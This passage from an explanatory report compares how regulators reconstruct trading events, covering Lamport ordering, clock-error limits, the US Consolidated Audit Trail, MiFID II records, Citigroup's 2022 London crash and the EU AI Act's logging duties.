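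In a 1978 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to extend the sequence across machines. An event "happened before" another in any of three cases:

- Both took place on the same machine, and that machine put one ahead of the other.
- One was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps connects them.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent. They may have happened at different times, but the messages are not enough to determine which came first.

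In the following invented records, a firm sells 500 shares on Exchange 1, learns of the sale and sends a second order to Exchange 2, where another customer has cancelled an order to buy.

| Event | Machine | Seconds after 14:45, by its own clock | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm | 12.3400 | Sends Exchange 1 an order to sell 500 |
| B | Exchange 1 | 12.3104 | Sells 500 at $29.90 and reports the sale to the firm |
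| C | Firm | 12.3412 | Receives the report |
| D | Firm | 12.3417 | Sends Exchange 2 an order to sell 500 |
| E | Exchange 2 | 12.3105 | Cancels another customer's order to buy 5,000 at $29.85 |
| F | Exchange 2 | 12.3121 | Sells the firm's 500 at $28.60 |

According to the timestamps, Exchange 1 sold the shares almost 30 milliseconds before the firm asked it to. The messages show that this is wrong, because the firm must have sent its order before the exchange could act on it. A therefore came before B, and for the same reason B came before C and D came before F. The firm's own records show that C came before D, so the order is A, B, C, D, F. Exchange 2's numbering also shows that E came before F.

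Six events make 15 pairs, and this settles the order of 11. The four open pairs are E with each of A, B, C and D. An investigator would probably care most about whether the buyer on Exchange 2 cancelled before or after the sale on Exchange 1, which is one of the open pairs.

Combining the messages with the clock readings also shows whether the firm's second order (D) or the buyer's cancellation (E) came first. Because A came before B, the firm's clock must be at least 29.6 milliseconds ahead of Exchange 1's. Because B came before C, it can be at most 30.8 milliseconds ahead. The firm therefore sent D no earlier than 12.3109 on Exchange 1's clock. The two exchanges' clocks differ by at most 200 microseconds, so E took place between 12.3103 and 12.3107 on Exchange 1's clock. The buyer therefore cancelled before the firm sent its second order and cannot have been reacting to it. The sale at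 12.3104 falls within the range for the cancellation, so it may have come before or after it.

A record from the buyer could settle whether the sale came before the cancellation. If the buyer's program logged the arrival of the $29.90 price and then sent its cancellation, a chain of messages connects the sale to the cancellation, so the sale came first. An audit trail that covers only orders would miss that chain because it leaves out the price reports that traders react to.

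Lamport also devised a way for machines to number events consistently with the messages. Each machine keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches it to every message. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number if necessary. An earlier event in a chain then always has a lower number. But a lower number doesn't show that an event came earlier, because two unconnected events will usually have different numbers too. An investigator who sorted by number alone would be inventing a sequence for them.

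### Should the limits be tighter?

The US limit for brokers was once much looser. According to a FINRA filing, its older rules allowed computer clocks to be off by a second. *Regulatory Notice 14-47* proposed cutting this to 50 milliseconds while leaving the limit for mechanical time stamps at a second. The CAT plan also adopted the 50-millisecond limit.

Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected when the SEC put the plan out for comment. She warned that with clocks out by as much as 50 milliseconds, regulators could establish the sequence of only 8 per cent of unrelated equity trades, according to the trade publication Markets Media. Lamport's method can often sequence records of the same trading order, but it offers little help in deciding which of two firms withdrew from the market first if they never exchanged a message and left at almost the same time. The flash crash raised questions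 of this sort.

In November 2016, the SEC approved a clock synchronization tolerance of 50 milliseconds for brokers as acceptable for the initial phases of reporting. According to its announcement, it also tightened the CAT plan by holding exchanges to 100 microseconds and requiring an annual review of industry standards by type of firm and system. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported that many people involved thought regulators had not gone far enough.

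The main argument against tighter clock limits is cost. Even the 50-millisecond limit was a burden for firms whose clocks did not record milliseconds, and the exchanges and FINRA asked the SEC to give those firms until February 2018 to comply, citing significant savings (Federal Register, 2017). In the 2017 survey, which had 143 substantially complete responses, estimates of the initial cost of a 5-millisecond limit ranged from nothing to almost $2 million, and about a quarter of firms expected no cost. For a 500-microsecond limit, only about 15 per cent expected no cost, and some estimated $5 million or more.

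Small brokers, defined in the survey as those with less than $500,000 in capital, have the stronger complaint. One or more of them estimated that a 5-millisecond limit would cost $100,000 to $499,999, which is at least a fifth of the firm's capital. But the percentages suggest that only about seven small brokers answered that question, and that three of those could not give an estimate.

The exchanges and FINRA concluded that no change was necessary. Their survey covered practices and costs, but not how many more events investigators could put in sequence at 5 milliseconds or 1 millisecond.

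Hardship for small firms is a good reason to exempt them from a tighter limit on clock error, but a weak reason to let the fastest traders keep the same loose limit. The SEC said in 2016 that one standard should not apply to every firm and system. The EU's approach fits that better, since it lets a broker's clock be a second out if the broker takes orders by telephone, while a high-frequency trader must keep a precise one. In the US survey, the 12 per cent of firms with the most events probably accounted for most of the total, so a tighter limit for them alone would improve much of the record.

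The time light takes to travel between exchanges suggests how closely clocks should be synchronised. The main data centres of Nasdaq and the NYSE, both in New Jersey, are about 55 kilometres apart, and light takes nearly 200 microseconds to cover that distance. If a sale at one and a cancellation at the other happened closer together than that, neither can have prompted the other, and knowing which came first would add little. Under their current limits, two exchanges' clocks can differ by about that much, and two brokers' clocks can differ by 500 times as much.

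### The November 2026 proposal

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, the 2012 rule that established the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The SEC would run the CAT itself, and limits on clock error would move into federal rules. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds, while those used only for manual events or for allocating shares among accounts would have to stay within a second (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

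The proposal would thus keep the 50-millisecond limit for brokers that the SEC accepted ten years earlier for the initial phases of reporting. Legis1 mentions no separate limit for exchanges. If the final rule held them only to 50 milliseconds, two exchanges' clocks could legally differ by up to 100 milliseconds, rather than 200 microseconds, although exchanges have commercial reasons to keep more accurate clocks.

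Firms would have to keep their synchronisation logs for at least three years, compared with five under FINRA's rule. An investigator who took up a case in the fourth year after the events might be unable to show that two brokers' clocks were only 5 milliseconds out, and would have to assume the full 50 milliseconds allowed for each.

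## Linking records across firms: the US Consolidated Audit Trail

An investigator who cannot tell whether two events belong to the same order gains little from knowing which came first. In 2010, SEC staff could not remove duplicate orders from the audit trails they had merged, and they eventually abandoned the merger. The CAT is meant to solve this problem for US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report what they did with an order, and a central system joins the reports into one history.

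### Twelve years from rule to finished system

The SEC adopted Rule 613, which requires the CAT, in July 2012. It left the design to the exchanges and FINRA, which had to write a joint plan, get the SEC's approval and hire a contractor. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), a web page that the agency has kept updating, the exchanges and FINRA filed a plan in September 2014 and replaced it five months later. The SEC published the new version in April 2016 and approved it that November, more than four years after adopting the rule. The process probably took this long partly because 18 exchanges, many of them competitors, had to agree on one design.

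In January 2017 the exchanges chose Thesys Technologies to build the system. In February 2019 they voted to replace it with FINRA, whose subsidiary FINRA CAT now runs the CAT. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail Compliance Rule* (2017) was based on large brokers starting to report in November 2018 and small ones a year later, but the project had missed the first date before the exchanges chose a new contractor.

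In April 2020 the SEC reset the schedule, letting brokers begin reporting in five phases and making allowances for the pandemic. The instructions to brokers were still changing. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), a manual of more than 400 pages, lists 11 revisions, made between August 2020 and October 2021, to the version for one of the later phases. They added new kinds of report, removed fields and corrected mistakes in earlier revisions. By September 2021 the order data were reliable enough for FINRA to retire OATS, its older audit trail.

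The customer database took longest. The plan had called for customers' social security numbers, but in March 2020 the SEC allowed a coded substitute. The exchanges and FINRA declared the whole system complete on 15 July 2024. The SEC later wrote that it had not expected the work to take eight years from the plan's approval. More than four of the twelve years since the rule were spent getting a plan approved, and another two were spent on a contractor that did not finish the job.

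### Following one order

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares at up to $20.00. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which divides orders among trading venues. Broker B sends 600 shares to Exchange 1 and 400 to Exchange 2. Exchange 1 fills its whole order, but Exchange 2 fills only 100 shares before the customer cancels the rest.

| Reporter | What it reports | Its own order number | Number both sides report |
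|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | New order: buy 1,000 | A1 | |
| Broker A | Routes 1,000 to Broker B | A1 | R50 |
| Broker B | Accepts 1,000 from Broker A | B9 | R50 |
| Broker B | Routes 600 to Exchange 1 | B9 | R71 |
| Exchange 1 | Accepts 600 | X3 | R71 |
| Broker B | Routes 400 to Exchange 2 | B9 | R72 |
| Exchange 2 | Accepts 400 | Y8 | R72 |
| Exchange 1 | Executes 600 | X3 | |
| Exchange 2 | Executes 100 | Y8 | |
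| Broker A | Receives the customer's request to cancel and cancels its route | A1 | R50 |
| Broker B | Receives Broker A's request and cancels its route to Exchange 2 | B9 | R72 |
| Exchange 2 | Cancels the remaining 300 | Y8 | |
| Broker B | Confirms the cancellation to Broker A | B9 | |
| Broker A | Records the cancellation | A1 | |

Each firm's own number links that firm's records, so A1 connects the customer's instruction to the route. When Broker A sends the order on, it attaches the number R50, which Broker B must report beside its own number, B9. This joins the two brokers' records, and R71 and R72 join Broker B's records to those of the exchanges in the same way. The industry calls this a daisy chain. Once the central system has followed the chain to both ends, it gives all 14 records a single identifier, the CAT-Order-ID. An investigator who starts with the 100 shares bought on Exchange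 2 can use this identifier to find the customer's account, the other 600 shares and the cancellation.

Linking the records this way requires very little cooperation between firms. Broker A never learns the numbers X3 and Y8, and no firm has to carry one universal number through its systems. If Broker A changes the order and gives it a new number, it also reports the old one, so the chain continues.

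The matching also doesn't depend on clocks. Two reports of a hand-off match if they give the same sender, receiver, date, security and shared number. If the receiver is an exchange, they must also give the same name for the connection that carried the order. A clock that is 40 milliseconds wrong doesn't break any links. But an investigator who wants to know whether Exchange 1 executed its 600 shares before or after the customer's request reached Broker A still has to compare two clocks.

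The chain also covers orders that one exchange passes to another, which were the most likely source of duplicates in 2010. These orders go through a routing broker, which also files reports. The chain therefore runs from the customer's broker to the first exchange, the routing broker and then the second exchange, so an investigator counts only one order.

### How links break

The shared number has to match exactly. In an example from the CAT NMS Plan's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter*, a broker routes an order as AB_0001, and the chain breaks if the receiver reports it as AB001. Some exchanges' systems can cause the same problem by stripping certain characters or spaces from the numbers they receive.

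Broker identifiers also cause mismatches. Most brokers have several, assigned by different exchanges and FINRA, and two firms reporting a hand-off have to use the same ones. If they have not agreed on which ones, they can use a default from a list that FINRA CAT publishes daily.

Order numbers can also repeat, because many trading connections require a number to be unique only on that connection. If Broker A has two connections to Broker B, it might send an order numbered 1234 for the same stock on each. The CAT ignores the connection's name when it matches reports from two brokers, so it can't match each acceptance to its route, and it marks all four records as unlinked.

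A firm can therefore file a correct report and still have an unlinked record because of another firm's mistake. FINRA CAT sends feedback about the failure to both the firm that filed the report and the firm named in it. However, if a broker marks a route as rejected by the receiver, or as abandoned because the receiver took too long to answer, the system reports no error when it finds no match. That makes sense for orders that really were rejected, but a broker that used the mark carelessly could hide broken links.

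Some trading firms want to end this double reporting for orders sent to exchanges, because the exchange also reports them. In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on the idea. Having only one report per hand-off would eliminate mismatches, but it would also remove the second record that can reveal an error in the first.

### How many histories are complete

FINRA's rule defines the error rate as the percentage of reportable events whose data do not fully and accurately reflect what happened. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, what that rate should be and how to calculate it. The method of calculation matters because even when the error rate per record is low, the rate of broken histories can be much higher.

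An order can change hands five times, going from a small broker to a larger one, then to a firm that divides orders, then to an exchange, which sends it through its routing broker to a second exchange. Suppose each hand-off has a 98 per cent chance of matching, similar to the rate FINRA achieved when it compared OATS with the exchanges' data in the winter of 2011–12. The chance that all five match is then 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, so about one history in ten has a gap. At 99.9 per cent per hand-off, about one in 200 does.

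If firms corrected three-quarters of the failed matches, the match rate would rise from 98 to 99.5 per cent, and 97.5 per cent of five-step histories would be complete.

Failures probably aren't spread at random, although the calculation assumes they are. A firm whose software drops underscores will break every chain that passes through it. For a given number of failures, this leaves more histories intact overall, but it can cut off nearly all of that firm's customers from their trades. A good average doesn't help an investigator whose suspect trades through that firm. To repair such a chain by hand, the investigator has to look for records with similar times, sizes and prices, so the accuracy of the clocks matters again.

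### Recognising one customer at several brokers

Regulators can trace a linked order to an account at one broker. To uncover a scheme that uses several brokers, such as layering orders through accounts at two firms, they also need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

Each broker assigns its own code to each account, and the code must not be the customer's actual account number. A customer's accounts at two brokers therefore have unrelated codes. The CAT links them with a CAT Customer ID, which it derives from the customer's tax number without receiving that number.

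The broker puts the tax number through a hash, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to run backwards. It sends only the output to the CAT. Broker A and Broker C use the same calculation, so they send the same value for the same person. A system inside the CAT then transforms that value to produce the customer's ID, which the brokers never see. This second step probably matters because a US social security number has only nine digits. Anyone who knew the first calculation could run it on all billion possible numbers and find the one that gave a particular value.

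The CAT uses the broker's account code to attach the customer's ID to the order records. Regulators can then search for one ID across every broker and exchange. An investigator who has a suspect's tax number can look up the matching ID. The CAT no longer collects names, so an investigator who starts with a suspicious ID has to ask a broker for the customer's name.

The method works less well for foreign customers, who may have no US tax number. Their brokers use another identifier, such as a passport or driving licence, and also report the type of document and the country that issued it. A trader who showed a passport to Broker A and a driving licence to Broker C would receive two IDs and look like two people. The SEC acknowledges that this could make it harder to see the full extent of that person's trading. Someone planning to manipulate a market could use different documents on purpose.

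The CAT solves the problem of the hedge fund with five names that Berman described if the fund is one company with one tax number. If the names belong to five companies under common control, each with its own tax number, the CAT gives them five IDs. The SEC has a separate number for large traders, which it assigns to the person who controls the trading, but in March 2026 it dropped the requirement to report that number to the CAT. In its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the SEC reasoned that regulators could still monitor trading effectively because every customer would have an ID. That reasoning holds for a single customer but is less convincing for a group of related funds.

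### From Monday's trades to linked data

The same order of March 2026 set the current deadlines. For trades on a Monday, in a week without holidays, they fall as follows:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges file their reports |
| Tuesday, noon | FINRA CAT completes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data, without links |
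| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Firms file corrections |
| The following Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

Brokers and exchanges can report the same order to the CAT on different mornings because their reporting days end at different times. A broker's reporting day ends at 4:15 p.m., so the broker counts an order placed at 5 p.m. on Monday as Tuesday's and reports it on Wednesday morning. An exchange's day ends at midnight, so it reports the same order on Tuesday morning.

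Before the March order, regulators received the raw data on Tuesday at noon and the final linked data on the following Monday. They also received a daily provisional linked version, which FINRA CAT now prepares only on request. If a regulator asks before 4 a.m. on Wednesday, it should generally have the provisional version by 9 p.m. that day. After another flash crash, SEC staff could have most of the order histories, with uncorrected errors, in a little over two days, compared with the three months the data work took in 2010.

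The exchanges and FINRA all told the SEC that receiving final data on the sixth day was sufficient for their work. This is faster than OATS, whose data took eight days, but too slow to catch the "quick-hit" schemes that the SEC worried about in 2012. US share trades now normally settle the next business day, so the organisers of such a scheme could move their money then, before regulators have even the raw data. To freeze the money in time, regulators need a warning from another source, such as an exchange watching its own market.

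### The volume of data

The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day. The CAT received 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. Over 252 trading days, the 2024 total averages about 611 billion a day, more than ten times the planned volume. If all of them fell within the regular session, that would be about 26 million events a second. At that daily volume, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 600 million faulty records a day.

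Options account for much of the growth. A single stock can have hundreds of listed options, with different expiry dates and exercise prices, and market makers may revise their quotes on many of them whenever the stock's price moves. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of published option quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025.

In December 2024 the SEC stopped requiring the CAT to link options market makers' quotes. The CAT still collects the quotes and checks their format. The loss is probably modest, because market makers usually send their quotes straight to an exchange, with no long chain to follow. An investigator who needs to connect a particular quote to a later trade has to do so separately.

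### What the CAT leaves out

The CAT does not cover bonds or futures such as the E-Mini. It also does not link orders across the US border. A US broker that sends an order to a foreign firm reports the route, but the foreign firm does not report to the CAT, so there is no matching record. When an order comes from abroad, the CAT identifies the holder of the account at the US broker. If that holder is a foreign broker trading for its clients, the CAT normally does not identify the clients.

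Some chains have a gap inside a single firm. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one large order. The CAT should link the large order to the customers' orders behind it, but some brokers receive and execute orders in separate software systems that aren't directly connected. The SEC has excused these brokers from reporting the link until January 2028. Until they report it, an investigator can see that a customer wanted to buy 500 shares and that the broker bought 50,000, but not whether the 50,000 included the customer's 500.

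Spoken offers are missing too. Some options still trade on exchange floors, where market makers call out prices and brokers announce their customers' orders. The exchanges asked to exempt these announcements permanently. The SEC instead gave them until July 2030, noting that much of the information from the floor was already in electronic form.

Some electronic quotes also fall outside the CAT. When a large investor asks several dealers for a price, a dealer may have to confirm its reply before a trade can take place. Since January 2026 brokers have had no duty to report such replies. The CAT will still show the orders that lead to a trade, but not the prices that the other dealers offered, which an investigator might want to judge whether the customer got a fair price.

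Exchanges also do not have to report orders they reject. They told the SEC that they had not used these records for regulatory purposes, so dropping them may have little effect on everyday supervision. The effect on research could be greater, because a researcher using the CAT to look for trading races like those in London would probably lack some of the failed attempts.

The CAT also contains almost nothing about why a program acted. Under FINRA's rule, a broker reports who placed an order, when, for which account and on what terms. The field closest to a reason states whether the customer or the broker initiated a change or cancellation. Brokers do not have to report the software version, the prices the program had received or the limit it had reached. In the Knight Capital case, CAT data could have shown the runaway trades but not the old code that caused them.

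## Keeping records at each firm and venue: the EU's MiFID II rules

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in securities and derivatives, and a companion regulation called MiFIR, firms and trading venues store the detailed order records themselves and hand them over when a regulator asks. The EU has no central database like the CAT, and regulators routinely receive only a report of each completed trade, by the end of the next working day.

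These reports contain far less than the CAT's order histories, but they have two fields that the CAT lacks. One identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell, and the other identifies the person or algorithm that carried out the trade. The rules have applied since January 2018, and the UK kept them when it left the EU.

### Three sets of records

The details are in regulatory technical standards (RTS), which the industry refers to by number. RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), covers reports of completed trades. RTS 24, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), covers trading venues' records. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), applies to firms that trade by algorithm.

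| Standard | Who keeps or sends the records | What they cover | When regulators see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 22 | Firms | Completed trades | Next working day |
| RTS 24 | Trading venues | Every order, including cancelled and rejected ones | On request |
| RTS 6 | Firms that trade by algorithm | Software changes and tests, plus every order if the firm is a high-frequency trader | On request |

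A firm normally sends each RTS 22 report once, to the regulator in its home country, which can pass it on to other regulators. If the client is a person, the report gives their full name, date of birth and an identity number. RTS 22 ranks the acceptable numbers for each nationality, and the broker must use the highest-ranked one the client has, even if it has to ask for it. Two brokers with the same client should therefore report the same number, unless the client hides a second nationality from one of them. This avoids the duplicate IDs that foreign customers can receive in the CAT.

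Trading venues keep up to 51 fields on every order. They can store the data however they like, but RTS 24 requires them to deliver it in a common format, so a regulator avoids the mixture of layouts that slowed SEC staff in 2010. The fields include each order's priority in the queue, its visible and hidden quantities, and a sequence number for each event. An investigator can use these to rebuild the order book. A code shows whether the trader, the venue's software or the venue's staff changed an order. Venues must also keep rejected orders, which US exchanges no longer have to report to the CAT.

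A venue's records identify the client of the firm that sent the order, but no one further back in the chain. If that client is a broker with clients of its own, an investigator has to ask the broker about them.

RTS 6 requires firms to log every material change to their trading software, recording the date, what changed, who made the change and who approved it. At Knight Capital, such a log should have led investigators to the 2005 change that disabled Power Peg's share counter. It might not have shown that one server lacked the new code, because the rule does not explicitly require a list of the code on each server.

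Before launching an algorithm, firms must also test it away from live trading and set limits on its orders, positions and venues. They must write a validation report every year, which senior managers approve. The validation includes a test at twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. After a failure, an investigator can compare the report with what happened and see what the managers had believed about their systems.

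High-frequency traders must keep the most detailed order records and retain them for five years. RTS 6 sets out 63 fields in two tables, one for the decision or client instruction and one for the resulting order. The firm records its own number for the order beside the number the venue assigned, so an investigator can match the firm's records to the venue's. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, interprets the duty to keep these records as covering only a firm's own algorithmic trading on venues in liquid instruments, meaning those traded often and in large quantities.

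These 63 fields leave out the prices the algorithm had received and the rule it applied, so they can show which algorithm sent an order and when, to the microsecond, but not what prompted it. RTS 6 requires firms' surveillance systems to "replay" orders, but this means playing back the recorded data, not running the algorithm again.

### Who decided and who executed

One program often chooses which shares to buy, while another splits the order into pieces and chooses where and when to send them. RTS 22 treats these as separate decisions because either program, or a person doing the same job, could manipulate the market. Field 57 of the transaction report covers the decision to trade, and field 59 covers the execution.

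The table below shows part of a report on an invented sale, using codes from the filled-in examples published by ESMA (2016).

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3, venue's transaction code | ABCDEFG123456 | Matches the trade to the venue's own records |
| 7, buyer | Code of the clearing house | The clearing house stands between the two sides, so the firm does not know who bought |
| 16, seller | Code of Firm X | Firm X sold its own shares |
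| 28, time | 5 May 2018, 09:10:33.124 | When the trade took place |
| 57, investment decision | CA1112223334445555 | A Canadian trader, identified by passport number, decided to sell |
| 59, execution | 4567EFZ | An algorithm chose how to sell |

An investigator learns from this report that a person decided to sell and an algorithm carried out the sale. If the price fell oddly during the sale, the investigator can then ask Firm X for the change log of algorithm 4567EFZ. They can also search for every other trade with that code, because a firm must use the same code for an algorithm on all markets and can never reuse it for a different one. Searching for the transaction code should turn up the buyer's report of the same trade.

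Field 57 is blank when a client made the decision. Field 59 is always filled in, with "NORE" if the client or someone else outside the firm dictated how to trade. Venues keep the same two identifiers for orders that never traded. In a layering case, the venue's records could therefore show which algorithm entered the cancelled orders.

When several people or programs share a decision, the firm reports only the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. A firm could choose criteria that usually point to an algorithm and so keep its traders' names out of field 59. The rules also leave some doubt about whether a small software update needs a new algorithm code, so an investigator may need the change log to find out which version made a trade.

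### The crash of 2 May 2022

Just before 9 a.m. on 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker-dealer set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk of a client's futures trade. Two UK regulators investigated what followed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices firms' behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the events in detail.

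At 08:54 the trader, who meant to sell $58 million of shares, typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a basket of orders worth about $444 billion. The trader checked only one figure on the screen, which normally showed the basket's value. But the price feed was down and the software used a price of −1, so the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked right for the intended sale.

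At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and showed only that the system could not find the figure. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. A final box gave the value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended basket | | $58 million |
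| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to trade | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which limited the damage. At 09:07 the trader saw on a risk system a large negative position that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold about 24 times the intended amount. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

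The firm had the evidence on its own screens throughout. Within six seconds, its monitoring software raised 284 alerts about oversized orders and showed that they all came from one trader. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the people covering for it telephoned trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team e-mailed about the problem at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

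### What the records established

The regulators could time the morning's events to the second, but most of the decisive facts must have come from Citigroup's internal systems and staff, because the trader made the mistake before any order reached an exchange. Transaction reports should have identified the trader in field 57, but none of the three standards has a field for which box someone typed in, what the screen displayed or which warnings they dismissed.

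The history of the firm's settings also mattered. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, during the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the crash. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since May 2013, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA therefore based its fine on the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, starting from 15 per cent of that sum. After reductions, including one for early settlement, the fine was £27.8 million.

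The PRA fined Citigroup another £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it, describes this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The case covered four years of weak controls. Traders on another desk had changed a limit on order values 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, a count that depended on a record of each change. In May 2021 a software defect that had disabled a control months earlier let Citigroup's order router send more than a million orders to an exchange in half an hour. The exchange noticed the problem first and told Citigroup.

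Citigroup tightened two limits within four days of the crash and added the missing block on 13 May 2022, so it evidently understood the main cause by then. The regulators issued their notices on 17 May 2024, just over two years after the crash, but that period also included an outside review ordered by the PRA in July 2022, the wider investigation and the settlement, so it is a poor measure of how long the reconstruction took. The seller had found its own mistake within 15 minutes, whereas in 2010 SEC staff had to work out which of thousands of firms had stopped buying.

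The notices are also narrower in scope than the 2010 report. Both state that Citigroup's sales coincided with the fall in European share prices, but neither calculates how much of the fall the sales caused. To calculate that, investigators would need the exchanges' order books, including the orders of everyone who stopped buying that morning.

### One database or many archives

EU regulators see completed trades sooner than US regulators do. If a trade happens on a Monday, EU regulators should receive a report by Tuesday evening that includes the client's name and the algorithm's code. US regulators can see the raw CAT data on Wednesday morning. But the CAT data includes cancelled orders, which EU regulators get only by asking the venue.

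The EU therefore relies more on firms to notice that something is wrong. RTS 6 requires firms to run an automated surveillance system that produces alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. The FCA also runs its own surveillance on data from market participants, but a firm that neglects its monitoring weakens the whole system. In August 2022, three months after the crash, the FCA fined the same Citigroup firm more than £12.5 million for gaps in its surveillance between 2015 and 2018.

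Following an order through several firms is slower in the EU because it has no equivalent of the CAT-Order-ID. If an order passes through three brokers and each takes a week to answer a request, an investigator who has to learn the name of the next broker from the previous one needs three weeks. With the CAT, one search covers the whole chain once the linked data is ready.

Errors can also stay hidden for longer when records remain at the firms. The CAT compares both sides' reports of a hand-off within days. In the EU, a regulator may learn that a firm's order records are faulty only when it asks for them, much as the panel investigating the Iberian blackout found that recordings were missing. RTS 22 and RTS 6 reduce this risk by requiring checks of firms' records against data from regulators and venues, but the firms run these checks themselves.

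National borders complicate reconstruction more in Europe than in the US. Citigroup's sales took place on exchanges in 13 countries, each with its own regulator, so rebuilding all the order books could mean going through 13 regulators, including those of Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. In the US, the CAT covers every stock exchange in one system, though it doesn't cover foreign exchanges. The EU's advantage is that its identity codes work across countries, so the same client should have the same code in Paris and Madrid.

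The EU's design was quicker to introduce. The Commission adopted the three standards in mid-2016 and they took effect 18 months later, while the CAT took 12 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the EU's advantage, because its regulators already had a system of trade reports under an earlier directive. Leaving the records with firms and venues also avoids building one enormous database, but every firm pays for its own storage and reporting, and regulators spend staff time collecting records for each investigation.

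A breach of the CAT could expose the orders of almost everyone who trades US shares. No single archive in the EU holds that much, so a breach of one exchange would expose only the orders sent there. The EU's trade reports are more sensitive in one respect, because they contain names and dates of birth, which the CAT no longer collects.

### A change of format

The EU has amended Article 25 of MiFIR, which covers order records. According to ESMA, the amendments will apply only when a revised RTS 24 does. Until then, venues follow the article as it stood in January 2024 and record the existing 51 fields. An investigator whose case spans the change will have to combine records in the old and new formats.

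The UK now sets its own rules, so changes to the EU's rules do not automatically apply there. If the two sets of rules diverge, a sale like Citigroup's, by a UK firm on European exchanges, could be recorded in different formats by the firm and the exchanges.

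## Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI in many sectors, requires automatic records but lists their contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, with four items. For every other system, the company that makes it has to work out which events to record. By comparison, MiFID II requires a high-frequency trader to fill in 63 fields for its orders.

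None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the amended wording.

### Which systems, and who is responsible

The logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Share trading is not listed, so MiFID II remains the main source of record-keeping rules for trading programs.

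A system in an Annex III area is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its assessment and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically.

Cars and aircraft fall under a separate part of Annex I, and their logging requirements must come from their own sector laws. The July amendments moved machinery into the same group. The European Commission must now write matching rules for machinery, including the provider's duty to keep logs. The articles it has to carry over don't include the one on users' logs, so a factory might have no equivalent duty.

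The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A deployer can become a provider, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's maker must then help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

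### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which a change has gone beyond what the provider originally assessed
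- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor it in use

All three purposes concern how the system behaves overall. A log could serve them well and still contain too little to explain one decision to the person it affected.

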